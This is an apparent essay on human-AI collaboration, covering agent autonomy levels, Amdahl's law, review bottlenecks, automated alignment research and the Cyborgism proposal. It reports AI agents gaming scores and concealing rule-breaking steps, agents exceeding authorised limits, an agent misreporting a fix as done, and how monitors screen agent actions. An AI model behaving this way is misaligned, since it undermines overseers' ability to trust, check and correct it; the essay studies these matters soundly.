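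Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Training a model on such ratings may teach it to take over decisions that users would later wish they had made themselves. They also found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

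The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because one conversation rarely shows what a user did afterwards. A few did, including some in which users sent messages the AI had written and came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me". Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

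A high rating isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Some people may want to defer to someone else, and an exhausted person may be glad of a ready-made letter. Asking users again a few weeks later would help separate those cases from the ones they regret.

### The reverse centaur

Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is a worker who has to keep up with a machine's pace and takes the blame for its errors. This worker has much less choice about how to use the AI than the people described so far. Weiss notes that some research uses the term more broadly, for any collaboration that the AI drives.

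Imagine a hospital that buys an AI to read scans and then gives a radiologist 240 of the AI's readings to approve in an eight-hour day. She has two minutes for each. If a careful reading takes ten minutes, she can do 48 properly and has no time for the other 192. She signs all of them, so when the AI misses a tumour, the hospital can say that a qualified doctor approved the scan.

She will look like someone with automation bias, but warning her about it won't give her more time. She may also lose her skill at reading scans unaided while remaining responsible for catching the AI's mistakes. The same can happen to anyone who has to approve AI agents' work faster than they can review it.

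The radiologist needs enough time to check the AI's readings properly, and the authority to reject them without being penalised for being slow. If the hospital won't provide either, it should take responsibility for the AI's errors. The same AI could also work at her pace, for example by giving a second opinion after she has read a scan. She would then be much closer to an ordinary centaur.

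## Autonomous systems: what full delegation gains and costs

A hospital that can't give its radiologist enough time to check an AI's readings could stop asking her to check them. An autonomous system takes delegation further, since it may return only the finished result. The person gets most of her time back but sees much less of the work.

### The working loop

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI agent to find out why the checkout page has been slow since Tuesday and fix it. Software gives the language model this goal and a list of available tools as text. The model first writes a plan, which might be to read the server logs, find out what changed on Tuesday and test a fix.

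It then writes a command, such as a request for Tuesday's records, and the software runs the command and adds the output to the text. If the records show that a new discount feature searches the database forty times per visit, the model revises its plan and rewrites that feature. It times the page again and tries something else if the page is still slow. When the model writes that the work is finished, the loop stops and the owner gets a report.

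The model can use only what gets into the text. For example, it might time the page on a test copy with ten products when the real shop has ten thousand. The test copy is now fast, so the model reports to the owner that the problem is solved, and nothing later in the loop corrects the mistake.

Long tasks leave more room for such mistakes. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time and no later step repaired an error, a 50-step run would be error-free about 61 per cent of the time, and a 100-step run about 37 per cent. Agents often do better because many mistakes produce an error message, and the model can try again. Mistakes that look like success are more likely to go uncorrected.

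### Where a person can stand in the loop

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user of an agent. For each role, they imagine the same agent, with the same model and tools, being asked to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Role of the user | How the work goes | How the user can intervene |
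|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research. The agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code. | The agent acts only when the user asks or approves |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading. | Edit the agent's work, or take over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user which literature to explore further. | Comment, pause the agent or ask for changes |
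| Approver | The agent chooses the sources, data and analysis. It asks for passwords and for a yes or no on the report's format. | Approve or refuse when the agent asks |
| Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. | Read the activity log, or switch the agent off |

Because the model is the same in every row, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose, not as an automatic result of better models. The roles describe how a product is designed, but people don't always use it as intended. A self-automator may accept whatever an agent produces, even if the agent was built for collaborators.

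Scales like this one go back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for controlling undersea equipment remotely, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. There are now many scales, and some use the same label for different levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has levels from AL0 to AL4 and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The research organisation Epoch AI has levels from AL0 to AL5, so "AL4" is the second-highest level on its scale but the highest on the metamodel's.

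What brings the person in also matters. Wulf and colleagues describe agents that call for help when they are uncertain, workflows that always stop at a step reserved for a human, and systems that a supervisor may interrupt at any time. The agent that fixed the shop's test copy would not have called for help, because it had no sign that anything was wrong. A fixed stop before any change to the live site would at least give the owner a chance to try the page herself.

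An approver depends heavily on the agent's choice of when to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential, and that people who have stopped paying attention will approve things they shouldn't. They add that an agent with aims of its own could gradually get a bored user to approve riskier actions.

### Amdahl's law

The main argument for removing human steps comes from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers first used to work out how much a program gains from running on many processors when part of it can't be split up. In joint work, the human steps play the part of the section that can't be split. If they take a share *h* of the original time, and an AI does everything else *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

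1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, and 20 of them went on steps that a person still has to do. If an agent does the other 80 hours of work in eight hours, the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agent took no time, the job would still take 20 hours, so it cannot be done more than five times as fast.

| Human share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Upper limit |
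|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once the agent is ten times faster, making it ten times faster again raises the speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the human's 20 hours instead would raise it to 5.6, and might be possible without new technology, simply by checking less. Developers therefore have a reason to turn tools that wait for instructions into agents that act without them.

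A software developer surveyed in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described drafting a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finishing it, including review, in two days instead of two weeks. If two weeks means ten working days, that is a fivefold gain, and an AI that wrote the draft instantly would save only another 20 minutes. This is one person's estimate, but Anthropic describes the same bottleneck. It reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint there, which the company calls a case of Amdahl's law.

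The person's own time limits how much she gains from running several agents at once. She can check one agent's output while another works, so she no longer loses the eight hours of waiting. But if each job still needs 20 hours of her time, she can finish at most five jobs in the 100 hours one job used to take.

The formula treats human steps only as delays, but some of them prevent losses. Say checking takes ten of the 20 human hours, so dropping it saves ten hours per job. If one unchecked job in ten goes wrong in a way the check would have caught, and each failure takes 100 hours to fix, the average loss is also ten hours per job and the company gains nothing. It should drop the check only if failures are rarer or quicker to fix than this. To decide, it needs to know how often the agent fails unnoticed, which is hard to find out once the checking stops.

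### When the reviewers can't keep up

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

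Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of this increase. The main estimate of its effect, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, was a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that could have been due to chance. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the true effect remains uncertain.

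The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. This is what happened to review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. By a rough calculation, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests in total than before, but three times as many needed attention. The company avoided Amdahl's limit by letting more code through without careful human review.

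He and colleagues found no sign that this had caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers did it well enough. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that works but will be hard to change in three years. If the AI that reviews the code has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote it, it may miss important problems that a human reviewer would have caught.

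The company also gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, and much of its code was recent. The gain was clear in repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was too small to distinguish from chance. A bank with thirty-year-old software probably wouldn't get the same results.

### Research with a score and research without one

Software companies can at least test whether a program runs. In research, an agent may have to work out what would count as a good answer. Two studies from the summer of 2026 examined the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one in each situation.

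In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents to train small language models out of ten bad habits, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each habit in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, waited for a second AI to approve the code, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and started again.

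The scoring made it hard to succeed by a trick. Each habit had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so failing to improve on any one test reduced the score to zero. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also included one test that the agents didn't know about, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

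For all ten habits, the best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the habits in almost all of the longer simulated conversations designed to provoke them.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't change their performance, though these agents had also read the same literature as the agents that weren't given one.

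An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, when they had cost about $130, not counting the hardware.

The monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the test or concealed a step that broke the rules. It is unknown how many cases the monitors missed, but because the test was hidden, cheating is unlikely to explain the main result.

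In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing power to answer each one. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in data that make a model unreliable. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

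They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the choices of experiment "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and writing code to reproduce every result. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

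The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and similar to the authors' own starting ideas. The agents then tested these ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up on them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers told the agents about many of the weaknesses that the human authors later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They gave serious and trivial objections similar weight. A person might have saved the project by telling the agents on the second day which objection was fatal, although the study didn't test this.

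Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. In a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Developers have released stronger models since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Since both studies used the same model, the difference in results probably has much to do with the task. Chen's agents could try a mediocre idea, see a low score and move on to another idea, 150 times over. Kirgis's agents had to judge whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly. In Chen's study, people had already done much of that judging when they built and checked the tests.

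This makes the failures in the second study fairly reassuring in one way, because experts who had spent months on the same questions noticed them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research where nobody has that advantage. It argues that, even if no AI tries to sabotage the work, agents could make a convincing case that a new system is safe while they and the humans overlook the same serious error. People would then deploy the system with more confidence than if they had never delegated the research.

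### What the AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its research Claude does. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5, where the AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without a person.

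Anthropic used its own models to rate its own work from internal records such as Slack messages, so a change in how staff describe their work could look like a change in who does it. The index also measures how the work gets done, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude had reduced that time to zero, the research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the rest of the work, where people still direct Claude closely or do the job themselves.

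People see very few of the agents' actions, according to the company's figures on oversight. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Each week, another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a human. In Feng's terms, software does most of the approving, and people are approvers or observers for a tiny remainder.

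OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more direct measure of how much help agents need. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

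But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, so most weren't fully delegated. An intervention could presumably be anything from a one-line reminder to a rescue, so that share doesn't measure how much time people spent. The success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

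Feng and colleagues propose a test that would make such figures easier to interpret. An evaluator runs the agent alone, then repeats the task with increasing human involvement, starting with approvals and then advice, until the agent succeeds often enough. The agent's level of autonomy is defined by the least involvement it needs to reach that point. The interventions in OpenAI's data come from everyday use, where a researcher may step in out of impatience, so the agent might have completed some of those tasks without help.

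### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In 2026, agents at leading AI laboratories went beyond what their developers had authorised. OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it later restricted work on its Astra model. Compute for Astra-class models then fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models. Restricting one system can therefore leave total automated research almost unchanged.

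*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues against full autonomy on the grounds that people face more risk the more control they give up. This is plausible because an error that a collaborator would notice at the planning stage can pass through a hundred further steps when nobody is looking, and an agent with access to payments or live websites can do damage before anyone reads its report.

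Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic expects possible benefits in science and health care but says that people might also become more likely to lose control of AI. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to achieve recursive self-improvement safely. It continues to pursue it partly because automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, and partly because an automated researcher could help align more capable systems and defend against dangerous ones.

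The safety argument has some support from Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced bad behaviour that researchers already knew how to measure. The argument is weaker for problems that nobody can yet score. The agents in Kirgis's study failed on these problems, and undetected errors in them would do the most harm. The argument also depends on how much of the automation goes to safety. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety, as did about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute in its study of the company's research, published on 5 November 2026, but Globaia reports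 that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

Feng and colleagues defend full autonomy on different grounds, and for narrower cases. If the material is too complicated for the user to follow, her interventions may make the result worse, as a chess player's usually do when she overrules a modern engine. They also think careful development of fully autonomous systems may be justified inside a closed environment, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. Chen's experiment nearly met both conditions, since the agents trained small models on isolated tests and human guidance didn't improve their scores. The owner of the online shop can't rely on either condition, because customers will use whatever the agent changes.

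The disagreement may be smaller in principle than in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. OpenAI describes even the automated researcher it hopes to have by March 2028 as working under human supervision. A company could accept Mitchell's rule and keep all its present agents, as long as a person remained formally in charge of each one.

But being formally in charge may not give a person much control. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can earn money after a single click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. They suggest that an outside body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, and renew the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. Such a certificate could confirm that an agent stops and asks before it changes the live site, but not that the owner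 reads the question before she clicks.

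## The proposal to use language models as simulators steered by a human

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, an independent AI safety researcher, and Janus, who publishes under that single name, proposed a way to speed up alignment research without handing the research to AI agents. In *Cyborgism*, they describe a researcher who works closely with a base model and supplies all the direction.

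They expect one or more powerful autonomous agents to take control of the long-term future away from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They mostly leave aside ways of delaying this, and aim to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before it happens, without making it happen sooner.

### OpenAI's plan to delegate alignment research

Dupuis and Janus were responding to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The company planned to train models with human feedback, train other models to help people judge work they couldn't easily judge alone, and eventually train models to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more of their time reviewing the AI's work, until OpenAI could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor" of the field.

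The plan assumes that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to produce, especially with AI assistance. OpenAI had some evidence that such assistance works, since people found 50 per cent more flaws in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. But a person checking a summary can compare it with the original text, and there is no equivalent reference for checking a new theory of how to control a system more intelligent than its makers.

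Leike and his co-authors had a related worry that the weakest model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first, in which case it wouldn't be much help with the original problem. They were somewhat reassured that language models "out of the box" aren't independent agents and don't pursue their own goals. Dupuis and Janus agree, but they object that turning these models into research assistants trains this property out of them.

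### Why a base model does not steer

A simulator such as a base model can write a long, purposeful argument by repeatedly predicting and sampling the next word. But Dupuis and Janus claim that it never steers, meaning that it never deliberately makes a less accurate prediction to send the text in a particular direction.

The reason is how developers train it. Suppose a story in the training data contains the words "She opened the door and found the room", and in stories like this the next word is "empty" 60 per cent of the time and "ransacked" 40 per cent. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that comes next. If it predicts 60 and 40 per cent, its average penalty is 0.67. If it favours exciting stories and gives "ransacked" 90 per cent, its average penalty rises to 1.42. The higher penalty brings no benefit, because the story is already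 written and no prediction can change it.

When people use the model, its predictions do affect how the text continues, since the software adds each sampled word to it. A model that cared about the ending could then steer the text toward the one it preferred. Dupuis and Janus expect a base model not to, because its training never rewarded it for doing so. That is a good reason to expect little steering, but it concerns what training encourages and can't prove what a particular network has learned.

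A model can also look ahead without steering. A footnote in *Cyborgism* points out that training adjusts the model's calculations at each word to improve its predictions of later words too. The model may therefore compute where a paragraph is going well before it gets there, even if this makes its prediction of the next word somewhat worse.

The model is also different from the characters it writes. The laws of physics apply to a burglar as they do to a falling stone, but the burglar's goals aren't part of those laws. Similarly, a base model can write a burglar in one paragraph and the detective who catches him in the next, each with goals that last only as long as the scene.

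### Four missing pieces

Dupuis and Janus list four things that people are good at and base models are not. They call these "missing pieces" of an agent, and argue that each gap looks like a strength if a person fills it.

| What the base model lacks | What goes wrong | How a person can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | A small change to the opening can send the text somewhere quite different, while an agent would find its way back to its aim | It will follow a line of thought in any direction, because it has no aim that would make it resist |
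| Long-term coherence | It loses the thread of a long document and gets stuck in loops | It can start afresh once someone deletes the old text, which is hard for a person who has spent a week on the wrong idea |
| Grounding in reality | It doesn't know today's date, or anything else about its situation, unless the text gives it away | It can take on almost any role and reason from a false or impossible premise |
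| Robustness | Its output varies greatly in quality, and errors lead to stranger errors | A few of its outputs may be unusually original |

The loss of coherence comes partly from predicting too faithfully. If a document shows a pupil getting three sums wrong, the fourth answer is probably wrong as well, so a base model may write a wrong answer even if it could do the sum. The same thing happens when the three mistakes were the model's own.

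High variance in a model's outputs helps only if someone can pick out the good ones. Suppose one of a model's continuations in fifty is brilliant and the rest are useless. No company could sell that model as an assistant, but a researcher willing to read all fifty might prefer it to a model whose fifty answers are all fairly good.

Dupuis and Janus have two objections to repairing the flaws instead. First, a system that keeps to its goal when disturbed, stays coherent through a long job, understands its situation and rarely fails is very nearly a capable agent, so anyone who works on these repairs is helping to build one. Second, a half-repaired model is a poor substitute for a researcher, and they expect dangerous agents to be close by the time the repairs are good enough to transform research, leaving very little time to benefit from safe ones.

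Developers have since made many of these repairs. Chen and colleagues' agents did useful alignment research for up to two days at a time, but in the same year agents at leading laboratories went beyond what their developers had authorised. Agents became useful and dangerous at nearly the same time, as Dupuis and Janus feared, though researchers have had at least some time to put them to good use.

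They also argue that training a model to be an assistant narrows what people can get from it. On this view, ChatGPT is still a simulator underneath, but users can access its knowledge only through the preferences and biases of one limited character.

OpenAI had also noticed that some of its customers found InstructGPT, an assistant version of GPT-3, much less creative than the base model. The company's tests on public benchmarks had not revealed this. But customers on average preferred InstructGPT, and people even preferred it to a base model a hundred times its size. InstructGPT seems to have really lost some abilities, though most customers apparently didn't need them.

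Dupuis and Janus suggest that companies have to train models this way partly to avoid embarrassing headlines, and that alignment researchers don't have this problem. A commenter objected that the bad publicity reflects real faults. If a model writes "Men are doctors; women are nurses" without being asked to play such a character, something may be wrong with its picture of the world, and a researcher should hesitate to think with it. The sentence might just be an accurate prediction of what some people write, but a researcher who wants to know about the world rather than what people write would still have to allow for it.

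### Agents, genies and oracles

An obvious compromise would be an AI that is helpful but has no lasting goals, such as a genie, which carries out an order and then waits for the next one, or an oracle, which only answers questions. *Cyborgism* uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Someone worried about global warming could build an agent with the goal of stopping it and let the agent act on its own. She could instead tell a genie to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, or ask an oracle how best to stop global warming.

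Dupuis and Janus object to the research that goes into building a genie or oracle, and leave open whether the finished system would be safer than an agent. A genie told to send a letter has to find the right address, write something suitable and notice if the message bounces. It needs nearly every skill an agent needs, and lacks only a goal that persists after the order is carried out.

An oracle needs most of these skills too. A base model may continue a question with more questions, so developers have to train it to try to answer. To answer well, it must split the problem into parts without losing track of them, know the current state of the world and rarely make mistakes. A model that does all this has acquired all four missing pieces. Dupuis and Janus conclude that an oracle looks much like an agent in a box, with a narrow channel to the outside.

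Consistent with this argument, engineers went on to build agents, commonly out of assistants that answer questions. An oracle is still less dangerous than an agent, because a written plan has no effect until somebody acts on it, and that person can read it first. But the work that improved the assistants' answers also improved the agents built from them.

### The cyborg and its "neocortex prosthesis"

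Their alternative is the cyborg in the alignment sense, in which human preferences alone coordinate the thinking. *Cyborgism* also requires the human to operate the model with specialised tools, have a deep feel for how it behaves and be able to partly predict what it will do. Someone who presses a button and accepts whatever the model produces is not a cyborg, even if the model is a base model.

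Dupuis and Janus compare prompting a language model to rolling a ball over uneven ground. Physics determines every bounce, but where the ball stops gets harder to predict the further it rolls. A skilled operator therefore lets the model write a short passage and then steers it again. Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, which shows alternative continuations as a branching tree. They would also like tools that show how quickly the model settled on a word, or whether it was drawing on distant parts of the text.

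Proponents hope that language models can help with kinds of thinking that don't need much agency. Because a model is trained on far more text than any person could read, it might identify similarities between a problem and one in another field. It might also restate a formal argument for someone who doesn't know the mathematics, or produce an idea unusual enough to help a researcher who is stuck.

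Their long-term vision, which they label "extremely speculative", is a "neocortex prosthesis", an external model so closely integrated with a person's thinking that it acts as an extra part of the brain. They base it on three claims about the brain:

- People learn most of what their brains do during their lifetimes.
- They learn mainly by predicting what they will perceive.
- This learning produces a generative predictive model similar in type to GPT.

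*Cyborgism* describes the last of these as the "most tenuous claim" and acknowledges a lack of background in neuroscience. Its evidence is the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, the success of training AI by prediction, and introspection, particularly about dreams. Dreams show that the brain can create vivid scenes without the senses, but not that it does so in anything like the way a language model produces text.

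The first steps of the plan could be useful whether or not this claim about the brain is true. People already imagine what a friend would object to, produce many ideas quickly and discard most of them, or suppose that a project has failed and ask what went wrong. To do the last of these with a base model, a researcher could start an email, dated next year, expressing regret that her project collapsed, and then read several of the model's continuations.

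The later steps depend on it much more. Dupuis and Janus imagine tuning a model to match one person's inner simulator, linking several people by having them share their personal models, and feeding recordings of brain activity into the model along with text. If the brain is not much like GPT, the recordings might be worthless as prompts.

They published the proposal with little evidence behind it, and said so. Janus had spent about six months working intensively with GPT-3, but reported that the model was still too weak to have been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research. The benefits were mostly indirect, such as a better sense of how these models behave and what they might do next.

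One reader doubted, because of Amdahl's law, that cyborgism would speed up research much even with better models. He wrote that he would be very surprised if it raised the rate of research by even 50 per cent. If the model did its share instantly, a 50 per cent gain would mean that people still had to do two-thirds of the original work. Another reader conceded that full agents would eventually outcompete human-steered models, but thought nobody yet knew how far research under human steering could go.

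Dupuis and Janus mainly hope that cyborgs will have thoughts a researcher would not otherwise have had. Amdahl's law can't quantify such thoughts or show that they are common.

### Does only the human steer?

Dupuis and Janus write that in a cyborg the human "is the only one steering". In their picture, the human redirects the thinking at certain points and the model continues it in between. One enthusiastic reader replied that this captures something important but is false if stated unconditionally, because the direction also changes while the model is writing.

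The doctoral student with her ten imaginary referee's reports, for example, chose the sentence about bus routes and deleted the rest. But she could choose only from what the model had generated, which included bus routes but not, say, the teachers' working hours. If all ten reports were based on the assumption that grades were the right thing to measure, she could not have removed it by choosing among them, and would have had to notice it herself and write something different.

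Janus had a similar experience. Choosing among continuations let them take a story wherever they wanted without writing a word, but they could control only a limited amount at once. They often didn't foresee what form an idea would take, and they felt they got far more out of the model than they put in.

The same reader asked how to think about simulated characters that pursue goals. The student's referee distrusts all the research on school start times, so the model predicts what someone trying to discredit that research would write. While the referee is in the scene, an aim that isn't the student's shapes the argument. Simulator theory attributes that aim to the character, not the model. This distinction is useful in practice because the student can end the scene or bring in a rival expert, and the model won't try to stop her. But it does little to help her if the referee has already persuaded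 her of something false.

The influence can be emotional too. Another reader who had done similar experiments described losing any barrier between his own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. Things the characters said could hurt him. He also warned that a model given gloomy text will continue it, and that this combines badly with lack of sleep.

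Janus replied that they knew the feeling and had designed interfaces to produce it. Seeing many continuations side by side gave them some protection, because it showed how arbitrary each one was. Things that felt true still affected them, and elsewhere in the comments they advised that only psychologically healthy and resilient people work this way. The reply doesn't resolve a tension in cyborgism, which aims for integration so close that the barrier disappears, even though a person needs some barrier to tell which of her thoughts came from the model.

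Another reader's most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person retains control over the cyborg they have become part of. Dupuis agreed that this question seemed critical, because the whole point of the project was to work out how to build systems in which the human stays fully in control. He also asked whether the reader worried more about cyborgs than about other systems with a human in the loop. That is a fair question, since a manager who approves an agent's work may also have lost control without knowing it, but it does not answer the objection.

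The critic feared that people who became cyborgs without understanding the process might end up under the machine's control, or in some state in between. Another commenter thought a failure would look less like a struggle for power and more like new goals that neither the human nor the model had at the start. That commenter still considered a cyborg easier to keep safe than an agent in many respects, because a cyborg with no agent inside it can't improve itself explosively, and its slow human half limits the damage it can do.

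Much of this dispute depends on what "steering" means. It can mean trying to bring about an outcome, and the human may well be the only one doing that if the base model really has no aims. But it can also mean influencing where the thinking goes, which the model does all the time. The first sense matters more for safety, because a model without aims won't work around attempts to correct it. However, a steady bias can harm the quality of the research as much as a hidden goal can. Researchers could estimate this influence by having the same people work on the same questions with different base models and checking whether the conclusions vary more with the person or with the model.

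The longer-term plan would also weaken the argument that the model has no aims. One commenter noted that a base model's predictions never affected its later training data, but that some of the proposals involve training models on human feedback, including data from users' own sessions. Such training could reward a model for changing what its user does next. *Cyborgism* acknowledges that tuning a model to suit its operator may make it more agentic if done carelessly.

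### Signs of goals in base models and assistants

Research from 2025 and 2026 complicates the contrast between aimless base models and goal-directed assistants, because some models released as "base" have learned to behave partly like assistants. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) shifted the internal activity of seven pairs of base and assistant models in a direction associated with analogies, then scored the text they wrote. Google's Gemma-2 assistants scored more than 2 points higher than the Gemma-2 base models on a combined measure, while the gap for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 was less than 0.7.

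*From Geometry to Behavior* attributes the small gap to instructions in Qwen-2.5's pretraining text, and notes that its base models can follow instructions. A model that follows instructions is partly a genie in the sense Dupuis and Janus wanted to avoid, even though following an instruction isn't the same as having an aim. Someone who wants a pure simulator therefore needs to test the model rather than rely on the label "base model".

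Base models can also plan, at least in a limited sense. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked inside the base and assistant versions of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, for signs that they were preparing a later part of their answer before writing it. On 13 tasks that involved planning, the assistant version passed all of them and the base version passed 54 per cent.

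In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, both the base model and the assistant planned towards the correct next step, but the base model also planned towards a wrong one and followed it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the wrong plan, the base model solved the problem. Here, assistant training seems to have selected between plans that the base model already had. In another problem, only the assistant planned to sort some digits, and suppressing that plan made it fail in the same way as the base model.

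These results come from a few tasks on one small model, and the plans concern what the model is about to write, not outcomes in the world. They fit the footnote about looking ahead better than the idea that the model is secretly an agent. Competing plans are also roughly what simulator theory would predict, since different writers might continue the same problem in different ways. But the results rule out a cruder version of the theory, in which a base model does not plan beyond the next word.

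*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of its main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. The tests recorded, for instance, how models rebuilt a falling tower and how many measurements they took when estimating a height. If goals belonged only to the characters a model plays, one would expect its persistence to vary more than this from role to role. Attributing goal-directedness to assistant training would require comparing these models with the same models before that training.

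In all of these tests, the researchers set the task. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let five models choose their own goals, as people had done in the same experiment, in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and a model named Centaur. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly. Separate runs of the same model behaved much alike.

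Molinaro and colleagues caution against letting current models replace people in choosing goals, though nobody has yet confirmed their result in practical work. The result supports cyborgism's proposal to leave goals to the human, but it doesn't show that a base model makes the best partner. It also gives a reason to leave goals to the human even if the assistant is harmless. If a hundred laboratories let the same model choose their research questions, many might end up working on the same one.

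## Steering a language model by choosing among its continuations

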